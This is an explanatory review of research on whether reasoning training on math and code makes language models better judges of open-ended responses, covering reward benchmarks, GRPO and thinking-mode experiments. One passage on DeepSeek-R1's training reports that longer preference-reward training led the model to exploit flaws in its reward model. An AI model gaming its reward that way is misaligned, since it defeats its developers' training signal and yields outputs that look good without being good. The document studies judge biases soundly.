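# Does reasoning training on math and code make a model a better judge of open-ended responses?

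## What is being compared: two kinds of training and two kinds of judging

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often use one model to grade another's responses. The grading model, called a judge, either scores a single response to a prompt or picks the better of two. Companies and researchers use judges to rank finished models. They also use them during training, where the judge's judgments determine which responses a new model learns to produce.

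Many judges are now reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Much of their reasoning training consists of math and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers. This training works well for math and programming, but its effect on how a model judges advice, conversation or fiction is much less clear, because these have no answer key.

Suppose a judge compares two solutions to the equation √(x + 6) = x. Both square the two sides and get the candidates 3 and −2. One keeps only 3, while the other, which is tidier and explains more, keeps both. Substituting −2 into the equation gives 2 on the left and −2 on the right, so the tidier solution is wrong. To catch the error, the judge must know enough algebra to make that substitution and must actually make it.

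Now suppose the judge compares two replies to a woman who doesn't know how to refuse her brother's third request to borrow money. One reply offers a few sentences she could use on the phone. The other asks what she fears will happen if she says no. The judge can't check either reply by substituting an answer back into a problem. Sensible people would disagree about which reply is better, and the judge needs some idea of what people in her position want and find useful.

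Solving the equation is a verifiable task, meaning that a rule, a test or an answer key can check the answer. The request for advice is an open-ended task, where quality depends on people's preferences. But if one of the replies had misread the woman's message and explained how to ask a brother for a loan, a judge could reject it about as confidently as it would reject the wrong root. So an open-ended prompt can come with two responses whose difference is checkable, and many "chat" tests for judges consist of such pairs.

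Researchers also differ on where to draw the line between checkable tasks and those that require judgment. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on thirteen numerical scales, from 0 to 5 to unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. They converted all scores to a 0–100 range and counted how often a score moved more than 10 points from its value on the 0-to-5 scale. This happened 11.8% of the time on four benchmarks with checkable answers and 19.9% of the time on four "judgment-intensive" ones. The second group includes IFEval, a set of prompts with explicit constraints, which other researchers grade with a program. IFEval was the most unstable benchmark in that group, at 26.0%, and moving it to the checkable side shrinks the gap to roughly 14.6% against 17.9%.

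### Scores, written verdicts and two sources of reasoning

*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), separates pointwise judging, where the model judges one response on its own, from pairwise judging, where it compares two. Most of the evidence on reasoning judges is pairwise and is based on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one.

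One way to use such pairs is to train a scalar reward model, which outputs a quality score directly, without written reasoning. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the usual recipe. Developers take a language model, replace the part that produces words with a part that produces a single number, and turn the two numbers for a pair into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

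If response A scores one point higher than response B, the probability that A is the preferred response is 73%. Training raises this probability for whichever response is labeled as preferred.

A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, often after reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *RM-R1* that scalar models are opaque and that the reasoning of earlier generative models was often too superficial to help. Training the model to reason is meant to fix the second problem.

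Reasoning training on math and code usually uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024). In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored higher. The reward normally comes from a reward model. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, which compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. The training maximises this reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

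In the best-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero purely on math, code and logic with rule-based rewards. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer and began to include checks, revisions and alternative approaches, without the model being given examples of these. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero remained limited at writing and open-domain questions.

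Distillation takes less compute. Developers fine-tune a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, and the model learns to reproduce that text word by word, without a reward. DeepSeek published several smaller models trained this way. Chen and colleagues report that their training used 800,000 examples.

The released R1 was trained on more than math and code, which matters for any study that uses it as its "math and code" model. After its first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on a mixture that included writing and other non-reasoning data. In the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a second round, DeepSeek added rewards from a safety model and from a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 preference pairs. If R1 judges conversation well, those pairs could be part of the reason. The distilled models are trained to copy R1's output, so they may get some of the same benefit.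 R1-Zero would be a cleaner test of reasoning training.

### How a label makes a subjective question checkable

The verification function in RLVR needs something to compare the model's answer with. There is no correct reply for the advice to the woman with the brother, but there may well be a label showing that a person voted for one of the two responses or that a stronger model scored one higher. Developers can ask the judge which response the label favours and reward a right answer as they would reward the right root of an equation. A model trained this way is a preference-trained judge, and the main examples are RM-R1, J1 and JudgeLRM. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the step as converting both verifiable and non-verifiable prompts into judgment tasks with verifiable rewards.

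The reward here depends only on whether the judge's verdict matches the label. If the people or models behind the labels favored long answers, a judge that prefers long answers will be rewarded, however poor its written reasons are. Luck also affects the reward more than it does in math. A model that guesses the solution of an equation is almost always wrong, whereas a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. This should mostly average out over many pairs, but it makes each pair less informative.

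The most common algorithm for the training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, first appeared in the paper DeepSeekMath. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and compares each one with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

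A is the advantage. The update makes an output, including its reasoning, more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

Suppose a judge writes five judgments of one preference pair, and three of them pick the labelled response. With a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.6. The squared deviations are 0.16 for each correct judgment and 0.36 for each wrong one. They average 0.24, so the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49, about +0.82, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.6)/0.49, about −1.22.

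These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squares by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size, as statisticians often do, gives +0.73 and −1.10. Using rewards of +1 and −1, as *RM-R1* does, gives the same figures because the formula rescales the rewards.

The formula also means that a judge learns mostly from pairs on which its five judgments differ. When all five agree, every reward equals the mean and the advantage is zero, so the judge learns nothing from pairs it always gets right or always gets wrong. When four of the five are correct, the incorrect one gets an advantage of −2 and each correct one gets +0.5.

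### What the training might do

There are three rival claims about what reasoning training does for a judge.

On the narrow view, math and code training improves judging only where answers can be checked, because a model that can solve a problem can see which solution is wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is built on the converse assumption that a model that cannot reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Judging advice to the woman with the brother does not involve solving a problem of this kind, so on this view better solving should not help. R1-Zero's weakness at writing fits this view, although producing text and judging it are different skills.

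The broad view is that the training builds a general skill of evaluation. Chen and colleagues argue that preference judgments require extensive reasoning to work out someone's criteria, weigh them against each other and imagine consequences. R1-Zero's habits of checking and reconsidering might carry over to such work. A judge that rereads the woman's message before deciding is more likely to notice that she asked how to refuse and that one reply never tells her. This would be transfer in the strict sense of improvement on a kind of task that the training did not include.

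Another possibility is that the subject of the original training hardly matters, and a judge gets better at whichever judgments its developers reward. Training on preference pairs from conversations would then make a model better at judging conversations, whether or not it had trained on math. It would also teach the model the labellers' tastes, good or bad.

The cleanest way to separate these claims is to test one model on open-ended pairs with human labels, before and after training it on math alone. The narrow view predicts no gain, and the broad view predicts a clear one. Researchers could test the remaining claim by giving both versions the same preference training and checking whether the math training still made a difference. Real studies rarely do all of this. They often change the base model, the data and the amount of reasoning together, so their arguments rely heavily on benchmark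 scores.

### What the benchmarks contain

RewardBench comes from Lambert and colleagues, and JudgeBench from Tan and colleagues. The other commonly used benchmarks are RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), RMB (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). Most of them give separate results for each split, a part of the benchmark that covers one kind of prompt.

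| Benchmark and split | Size | Source of the label | What separates the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 358 pairs | Stronger against weaker model, or high against low rating; checked by hand | Overall quality, usually by a wide margin |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 456 pairs | Mostly trick pairs from an earlier benchmark, LLMBar; checked by hand | Mostly whether the response follows the instruction |
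| RewardBench Safety | 740 pairs | Type of prompt; checked by hand | Refusing or complying |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 1,431 pairs | Reference solutions, working code | Correctness |
| RM-Bench Chat | 129 prompts | Planted errors, confirmed by annotators | A factual error |
| RM-Bench Safety | 441 prompts | Type of prompt | Refusing or complying |
| RM-Bench Math and Code | 757 prompts | Answer keys, unit tests | Correctness |
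| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs | GPT-4 scores | Helpfulness or harmlessness |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | Votes by users of Chatbot Arena | Whatever the voter preferred |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, five pairs each | Answer keys, tests, rule checks | Correctness |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Answer keys, tests | Correctness |

Chat Hard and Safety are the two RewardBench splits that papers most often cite as evidence about non-verifiable judging. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with "subtle, but verifiable reasons" for preferring one response, and they largely got them. Of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, 319 come from LLMBar's adversarial sets. In the largest of these sets, with 134 pairs, the rejected response answers a different but closely related instruction. In another, it answers a similar instruction written by GPT-4. A judge can choose correctly in both sets mostly by checking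 which response answers the instruction given, with little need for taste.

Scores on two Chat Hard subsets show that they measure different skills. The scalar model Starling-RM-34B picked the right response in 91.9% of the pairs from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat questions, but in only 31.3% of the pairs with the neighbouring instruction. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was right on 67.6% of the MT-Bench pairs and 83.6% of the neighbouring-instruction pairs. A gain on Chat Hard as a whole could therefore come entirely from the trick questions.

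In 490 of the Safety pairs, the prompt calls for a refusal or some other harmless reply. In the other 250, the prompt only sounds dangerous and the right response is to help. Deciding which prompts deserve a refusal is a value judgment, but once that is settled, the correct choice is clear from the text of the responses. A judge's score depends heavily on its general tendency to favor refusing or complying. UltraRM-13B chose the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests but was right on 94.8% of the harmless ones with alarming words, because it nearly always preferred the response that complied. A higher Safety score may therefore reflect little more than a better-placed threshold for refusal.

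RM-Bench's Chat split is less open-ended than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues started with a collection of general chat prompts and removed 286 that had nothing to do with factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?". For each remaining prompt, GPT-4o wrote a correct response and then a version with factual errors. (The paper gives the number of remaining prompts as 183 in the text and 129 in a table.) Each response also has a short, a long and a formatted version, so a plain correct response can be compared with a longer or formatted incorrect one. Skywork-Reward, then among the best scalar models, scored 46.6% on such pairs, which is below chance. RM-Bench counts a preference for length and formatting as an error, but the same preference might well raise a model's score on a test made of human votes.

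RMB contains open-ended prompts from real users, covering 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios, with responses from 14 models. Its weakness is that its labels come from GPT-4, which listed five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then scored the responses against them. When Zhou and colleagues had people compare a sample of 200 pairs, the people agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A judge can therefore score higher on RMB by becoming more like GPT-4. The best scalar model on helpfulness was Eurus-RM-7B, whose developers had trained it for hard reasoning tasks. This is early but weak evidence for the broad view, because Eurus-RM-7B also differs from its competitors in many other ways.

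PPE Preference comes closest to measuring taste directly. Its labels are votes that 6,120 people cast in Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and choose the response they like better. But about 16% of the prompts (2,564 of 16,038) are math, and a judge could gain a little accuracy on those by checking answers. The other half of the benchmark, PPE Correctness, uses five standard question sets, including IFEval, and pairs a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model.

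JudgeBench has 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on code, and none that are open-ended. Tan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a judge should care first about whether a response follows the instruction, then about correctness, then about style. They show each pair in both orders and count a judge as right only if its two verdicts together favour the correct response. A judge that guessed independently each time, with no ties, would score 25% instead of 50%, so JudgeBench scores look low beside those from other benchmarks.

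### What a flat score can mean

If a model's score on an open-ended split doesn't change after math training, the training may have failed to transfer, or the model may have had no room left to improve.

On RewardBench Chat, the leading scalar models in the original paper commonly scored 97% to 99%. A judge at 97% gets about eleven of the 358 pairs wrong, so further training can raise its score only slightly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) collected new, harder prompts, and models scored about 20 points lower on average. Judges therefore still had room to improve, even where the older test could no longer measure it. Frick and colleagues also found that, among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with poorer results when they used the model to train another one.

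The highest achievable score is much lower on human votes, because people disagree. If 70% of users prefer response A, a judge that always picks the majority favourite will match a randomly chosen vote only 70% of the time. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues cite ceilings of 60% to 70% on older human preference datasets. PPE Preference probably has a similar ceiling, so a score in the high sixties could be close to the best possible. If another judge scores clearly higher on the same pairs, there was still room to improve.

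Chance is the remaining complication. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Whitehouse and colleagues count 10,200 pairs in PPE Preference, presumably the 16,038 pairs minus ties, which Frick and colleagues exclude when calculating accuracy. The standard error is about 0.5 points for those 10,200 pairs at 66% accuracy, about 1 point for RewardBench Chat's 358 pairs at 96%, and 6.5 points for JudgeBench's 56 math pairs at 60%.

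If two judges' scores are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error about 1.4 times that of a single score. To be significant at the usual 95% level, the difference must be roughly 1.3 points on PPE Preference and 2.9 on RewardBench Chat. A judge that starts at 96% on Chat would therefore have to reach almost 99% to show a significant improvement.

Miller recommends comparing the two judges question by question instead. Both tend to fail on the same hard pairs, and this comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. If their results correlate at 0.5, a gap of about 0.9 points on PPE Preference is enough to tell them apart. The comparison requires each judge's individual verdicts, so a reader with only the two published accuracies must use the wider margin.

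## Reasoning models used as judges without further training

The easiest way to test the effect of reasoning training is to have a reasoning model judge pairs of responses and compare it with an ordinary chat model that shares its base. Whitehouse and colleagues made two such comparisons while collecting baselines for J1. The chat models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions. (They have 8 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) The reasoning models are Llama models of the same two sizes, which DeepSeek distilled from R1. None of the four was trained specifically to judge.

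| Benchmark | Llama 8B | Distilled 8B | Change | Llama 70B | Distilled 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 59.4 | +3.0 | 65.9 | 66.1 | +0.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 58.4 | +3.7 | 65.7 | 71.1 | +5.4 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 69.3 | +15.3 | 69.5 | 80.8 | +11.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 73.7 | +4.2 | 85.4 | 86.9 | +1.5 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.5 | −1.8 | 48.6 | 46.0 | −2.6 |
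| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 40.9 | +10.7 | 52.2 | 54.6 | +2.4 |

FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs that test whether a judge notices broken constraints, such as a word limit. Its scores, like JudgeBench's, count only the pairs a judge gets right in both orders.

The 70B results fit the narrow view well. The distilled model is 5.4 points better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but only 0.2 points better at predicting human votes, far less than the roughly 1.3 points needed for statistical significance. The 70B Llama had room to improve by at least 2.4 points on the votes, since DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a scalar reward model trained on 237,000 preference pairs, scores 68.3 on them.

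Whitehouse and colleagues report only a total for RM-Bench, so the 11.3-point gain can't be broken down by type of prompt. More than half of the prompts are math and code, and even the chat pairs test whether a judge can spot a factual error, so the gain is not good evidence of better open-ended judging.

### Why the smaller model also got better at predicting votes

The 8B pair fits this pattern less well, because its gain on human votes is well outside the margin of error and nearly as large as its gain on correctness.

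Math prompts make up 16% of PPE Preference and can explain only a little of the 3.0-point gain. If the distilled model improved on them by 3.7 points, as it did on PPE Correctness, they would contribute about 0.6 points. Accuracy on them would have to rise by almost 19 points to produce the whole gain.

A likelier explanation is that the small Llama was often failing at a more basic task, comparing the two responses at all. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, it changed its verdict on 44.1% of the PPE Correctness pairs. On JudgeBench it was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. A judge that often chooses by position can improve a lot on any kind of pair by comparing the texts, and writing out a comparison may be enough to make it do so. Whitehouse and colleagues give no such figures for the distilled 8B model, so this remains a guess.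 If it is right, the gain on open-ended responses should shrink as models get larger, and the gain is indeed smaller for the 70B pair of models than for the 8B pair.

Both distilled models also score slightly lower than their counterparts on JudgeBench. This is also unexpected, because all the pairs have checkable answers and the narrow view therefore predicts a rise. Neither drop is statistically significant, however, since with 350 pairs that would take a difference of about 7 points.

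A limit on length may explain this. Whitehouse and colleagues capped each judgment at 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the fine-tuning examples averaged 6,094 tokens for math and 7,436 for code, but only 1,420 for general examples. If the limit also applied to the distilled models, they may have run out of tokens on hard problems before giving a verdict. That would lower their scores on math and code much more than on chat, so the true gap between the two kinds of gain could be wider than it appears in the table.

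### GPT-4o, o1-mini and R1 on RewardBench

Whitehouse and colleagues also list RewardBench results by split for three better-known models. GPT-4o is OpenAI's main chat model from 2024, o1-mini is one of its early reasoning models, and DeepSeek-R1 is the full 671-billion-parameter model. The last row shows approximately how large a gap between two models must be to be statistically significant, assuming their scores are independent.

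| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 |
| o1-mini | 94.4 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 94.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.3 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 97.4 |
| Gap needed | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Both reasoning models score far higher on the Reasoning split, which consists of math and code. On Chat they score slightly lower, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, and scores there were already so close to the maximum that they could hardly have done better.

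R1's 7.5-point lead on Chat Hard is the best evidence here for a wider benefit. But most of those pairs are deliberately misleading, and a judge can get them right by rereading the prompt, which R1 may do more. The result shows that R1's advantage extends beyond math, but not necessarily to questions of taste.

The result reverses on the safety split. o1-mini scores 7.2 points lower than GPT-4o, a significant drop, and R1 scores 1.7 points lower, which is not significant. Scores on this split depend heavily on how readily a judge favors refusals, so o1-mini may simply have a different threshold for preferring them. Long reasoning evidently didn't help it match the threshold the benchmark's developers intended.

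The same contrast is sharper on PPE, where o1-mini is 1.4 points behind GPT-4o on human votes but 13.7 points ahead on correctness. This comparison may be unreliable, though. Whitehouse and colleagues copied GPT-4o's scores from earlier work, and its 57.6 on PPE Correctness is 8.1 points below Llama-3.3-70B's score, a gap large enough to suggest that the set-ups differed. The three models also differ in size and training data, so even in a fair test, the differences in score couldn't be attributed to reasoning alone.

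### How much of R1's training was math and code?

R1's training went beyond math and code, so it helps to know what each stage contributed. DeepSeek tested the model after each stage, as Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and also tested the separate R1-Zero. The table shows scores on AIME 2024, a math competition, and on AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, two benchmarks of open-ended answers. In both of these, a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model.

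| Model | Training that produced it | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of conversational reasoning examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 mixed examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
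| R1 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus preference-based rewards near the end | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 comes closest to pure training on checkable problems, though it also included a small reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. Scores rose by 15 points on AIME and 5.7 on AlpacaEval, but fell by 3.8 on ArenaHard. DeepSeek concludes that this kind of training has limited influence on benchmarks of user preference.

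In the last stage, by contrast, AIME rose by only 1.7 points, while AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 and ArenaHard by 16.7. The general prompts used with the preference-based rewards covered creative writing, editing, factual questions and role-play. DeepSeek kept this phase short because longer training led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

The preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model. V3 compared each pair of responses to a prompt four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept the pair if the average difference in score was large enough. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. The verdicts followed the ArenaHard format, which may be one reason R1's ArenaHard score rose so much.

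These scores all measure how well R1 answers prompts, which is a different skill from judging. Still, R1's score of 68.0 on PPE Preference, 2.1 points above Llama-3.3-70B, may be partly due to what R1 learned of V3's preferences and partly due to its much greater size.

The distilled models were fine-tuned on a diluted version of this mixture. Of the 804,745 examples, 177,812 (22%) were general, including creative writing and open-ended questions, but these made up only about 6% of the text because the math and code examples are much longer. DeepSeek didn't put these models through reinforcement learning, so their results show the effect of copying reasoning, which may carry over to other tasks differently from reasoning that a model develops by trial and error.

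### From solving code to judging it

*CodeJudgeBench* gives a fairly clear answer to whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems improves judging, at least for code. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 1,055 competition problems and had strong models write solutions, repair faulty programs and predict the outputs for unit tests. They paired correct responses with incorrect ones, using test suites and known outputs to determine which were correct. Judges read the 5,352 pairs as text and have to work out what the code does without running it. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its score is the average over the two orders.

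Reasoning models lead by a wide margin. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 82.1% and Claude-4-Sonnet 79.9%, while the best model without long reasoning, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, reaches 59.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Even Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scores 65.6%. It beats two models trained specifically for judging, Skywork-Critic-70B (56.0%) and Self-Taught-70B (56.4%), though both are almost nine times its size.

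Special training as a judge doesn't guarantee a good result for reasoning models either. RM-R1-32B, one of the preference-trained judges, scores 62.6%, against 72.4% for Qwen3-32B and 76.4% for QwQ-32B, two general reasoning models of about the same size. These three models have different training histories, but four of the 14B models in the benchmark all start from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model and differ only in their later training.

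| Model | Training after distillation | Accuracy on code pairs |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.7 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Reinforcement learning on math, then on code | 73.9 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Further training focused on code | 66.0 |
| RM-R1-14B | Training as a preference judge | 63.1 |

AceReason gained 9.2 points even though Nvidia, its developer, never trained it to judge. This is good evidence that learning to solve problems can make a model better at judging solutions. But DeepCoder gained only 1.3 points, which could be chance, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as about as good at writing code as OpenAI's o3-mini. So learning to solve problems doesn't reliably make a model a better judge, even within one subject. Nobody has isolated the cause of the difference. It may be AceReason's math stage, but the two models' developers also used different data and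 methods.

RM-R1-14B's loss of 1.6 points could also be chance. The 32B version has a clearer loss, scoring 5.1 points below the distilled model it started from (67.7%). Jiang and colleagues suspect that datasets for training judges contain too little code and focus on general human preferences. If so, the result supports the claim that a judge gets better at whatever its developers reward, and suggests that it can get worse at other things.

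Judging code is partly subjective too. When Jiang and colleagues removed comments from the code, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3%, and when they restored the model's whole response, with its explanations, accuracy rose to 71.4%. Changing the order of the responses shifted some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points. The code is the same in either order, so the better reasoning models still react partly to presentation.

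### Preferences, facts and misleading cues

Unlike CodeJudgeBench, *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests the same models on both open-ended responses and exam questions. The open-ended responses come from four datasets of preference pairs, and the exam questions come from four subjects in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. The paper mainly measures how easily misleading cues sway a judge, but its scores without any cue are just as useful here. The models tested include R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model.

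The following figures average the cue-free scores from two of the experiments.

| Material | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, four datasets | 69.8 | 71.4 | +1.6 |
| Psychology | 79.0 | 82.0 | +3.0 |
| History | 66.5 | 75.5 | +9.0 |
| Chemistry | 52.0 | 83.5 | +31.5 |
| Math | 58.0 | 93.0 | +35.0 |

R1's advantage is very large on questions that require calculation, small on questions that require recall, and almost absent on preference pairs. This seems to strongly support the narrow view, with two reservations. First, choosing one of ten exam answers is closer to solving a problem than to judging someone else's solution, so the comparison exaggerates the contrast. Second, the preference sets aren't purely subjective, since one of them, Py-DPO, probably contains Python code, judging by its name.

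The scores are also noisy. On one preference dataset, Emerton-DPO, V3 scored 70%, 54%, 65% and 70% without cues in four experiments that should have measured the same thing. With that much variation, a difference of 1.6 points is too small to mean anything, but differences above 30 points are reliable. The distilled 70B model varied even more, with cue-free math scores from 37% to 57%. On average, it did no better than Llama-3.3-70B on the exam questions and worse on the preference pairs. These results shouldn't carry much weight, because it clearly beat the same Llama model on PPE Correctness.

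In one experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted a false statement that most people favored the wrong answer. R1's accuracy on preference pairs fell from 70% to 50% on average, and from 73% to 37% on Emerton-DPO, but it lost only about 2 points on the exam questions. A judge that can work out an exam answer can check the majority's supposed view against it, but may have little else to go on when comparing two pieces of advice.

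Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust than other models to a fake majority on preference pairs. In their results, however, the reasoning models seem somewhat more robust. R1 lost 20.5 points while V3 lost 32.5, and the distilled version of Llama-3.3-70B lost 27.8 while the original lost 36.5. But GPT-4o lost only 7.3 points without long reasoning, so reasoning training is evidently not the main thing that protects a judge from a fake majority.

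A fake expert endorsing the wrong answer had the opposite effect. R1's accuracy fell by about 11 points on the exam questions but rose slightly on the preference pairs. V3 lost 22 points on the exam questions, so R1's better command of the subject only halved the loss. Having a checkable answer therefore doesn't protect a judge from every kind of misleading cue.

R1 also tended to prefer whichever response came second, possibly because of its long reasoning. On Emerton-DPO, it was right 85% of the time when the better response came second and 60% when it came first. Wang and colleagues suggest that R1 treats earlier text as a draft and later text as the conclusion, because its training examples put reasoning before the answer. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses, and the preference grew stronger. But V3, which isn't a reasoning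 model, favoured the second response even more. It was right 93% of the time when the better response came second and 39% when it came first. The preference may therefore come from data that the two DeepSeek models share.

### Switching one model's thinking on and off

Most of these comparisons involve two models that differ in several ways. Some newer models avoid this problem because users can turn thinking on or off, so the same model can judge with or without first writing a long chain of thought.

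Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking off and on, showing each pair of responses in both orders. Each cell lists accuracy with thinking off first, then with thinking on.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
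| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

On math and code, thinking adds 19 to 21 points at every model size. On Chat, it adds 19 points for the smallest model, 6.6 for the middle one and 1.0 for the largest. This resembles the two Llama pairs, where the gain on human votes also vanished in the larger model. On RewardBench, though, the gain shrinks at least partly because scores near the maximum have little room to rise.

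The gap between the modes is larger on the Reasoning split than on Chat Hard for all three models, though only barely for the 4B one. Jayarao and colleagues write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap, and they take this as a sign that reasoning is crucial for ambiguous comparisons with no clear reference answer. But most Chat Hard pairs do have a clear answer. The 4B model's 18.7-point gain there is a real improvement in careful reading, which is useful in a judge, but it is little evidence about ambiguous cases.

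Thinking also reduced the 4B model's position bias on the Reasoning pairs, but not on Chat. On the Reasoning pairs, the model gave the same verdict in both response orders 76.4% of the time with thinking off and 96.4% with thinking on. On Chat, it did so 95.25% of the time in both modes.

The Safety results may be the most instructive. Thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7%. With thinking off, a written rubric that described a correct refusal and warned against refusing harmless requests raised it to 95.3%. The 1.7B model gained almost nothing from thinking and about 13 points from the rubric. The 0.6B model got worse with the rubric, probably because it was too weak to apply it. On these pairs, the judge mostly needed to be told whose standard to apply, and thinking could not supply that information. Much open-ended judging has the same problem, usually with no one to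 write a rubric.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to a larger model and two more benchmarks. It compares Qwen3 with thinking on and off at 1.7B, 4B and 8B, using JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The largest gains from thinking were again in math and coding. Gains on safety and knowledge questions were small, and in some cases the model did worse with thinking on.

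Zhang and colleagues then read individual judgments to find out why. Thinking helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps or compare several requirements. It made no difference when the better response was obvious. It made judgments worse when the judge brought in considerations that nobody had asked about. This last failure seems a particular risk for open-ended prompts, where a judge can always add another criterion.

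The paper also trained a small program to decide, from the prompt and the two responses, whether the judge should think before comparing them. On pairs similar to its training data, using the program matched or beat thinking about every pair, with roughly half the compute. A large share of judgments must therefore gain nothing from the extra reasoning.

These studies don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because turning thinking off leaves the model's weights unchanged, and those weights already reflect whatever reasoning training the model received. Comparing the two modes measures how much writing out a chain of thought helps when judging. If training on math had also improved the verdicts the model gives without thinking, both modes would benefit, and the difference between them would not reflect that improvement. Zhang and colleagues present their results as showing that skills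 from problem solving transfer to judging, but the results support the narrower claim that the reasoning a model learned on such problems is useful in judging math and code.

Legal answers contain both checkable claims and matters of judgment. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tested judges on Chinese legal responses with and without thinking, and found that thinking usually helped. It attributes this to judges getting better at comparing legal arguments, noticing unsupported claims and not being swayed by fluent prose. Two of these three skills involve checking something against the law or the facts, so the result is compatible with every view of what reasoning training does.

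Moral questions give a judge less to check. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models on moral scenarios with and without thinking, and measured how much they agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models most, it rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the rise wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. Thinking made three of the five models more consistent when the demographic details of a scenario changed, and made none less consistent.

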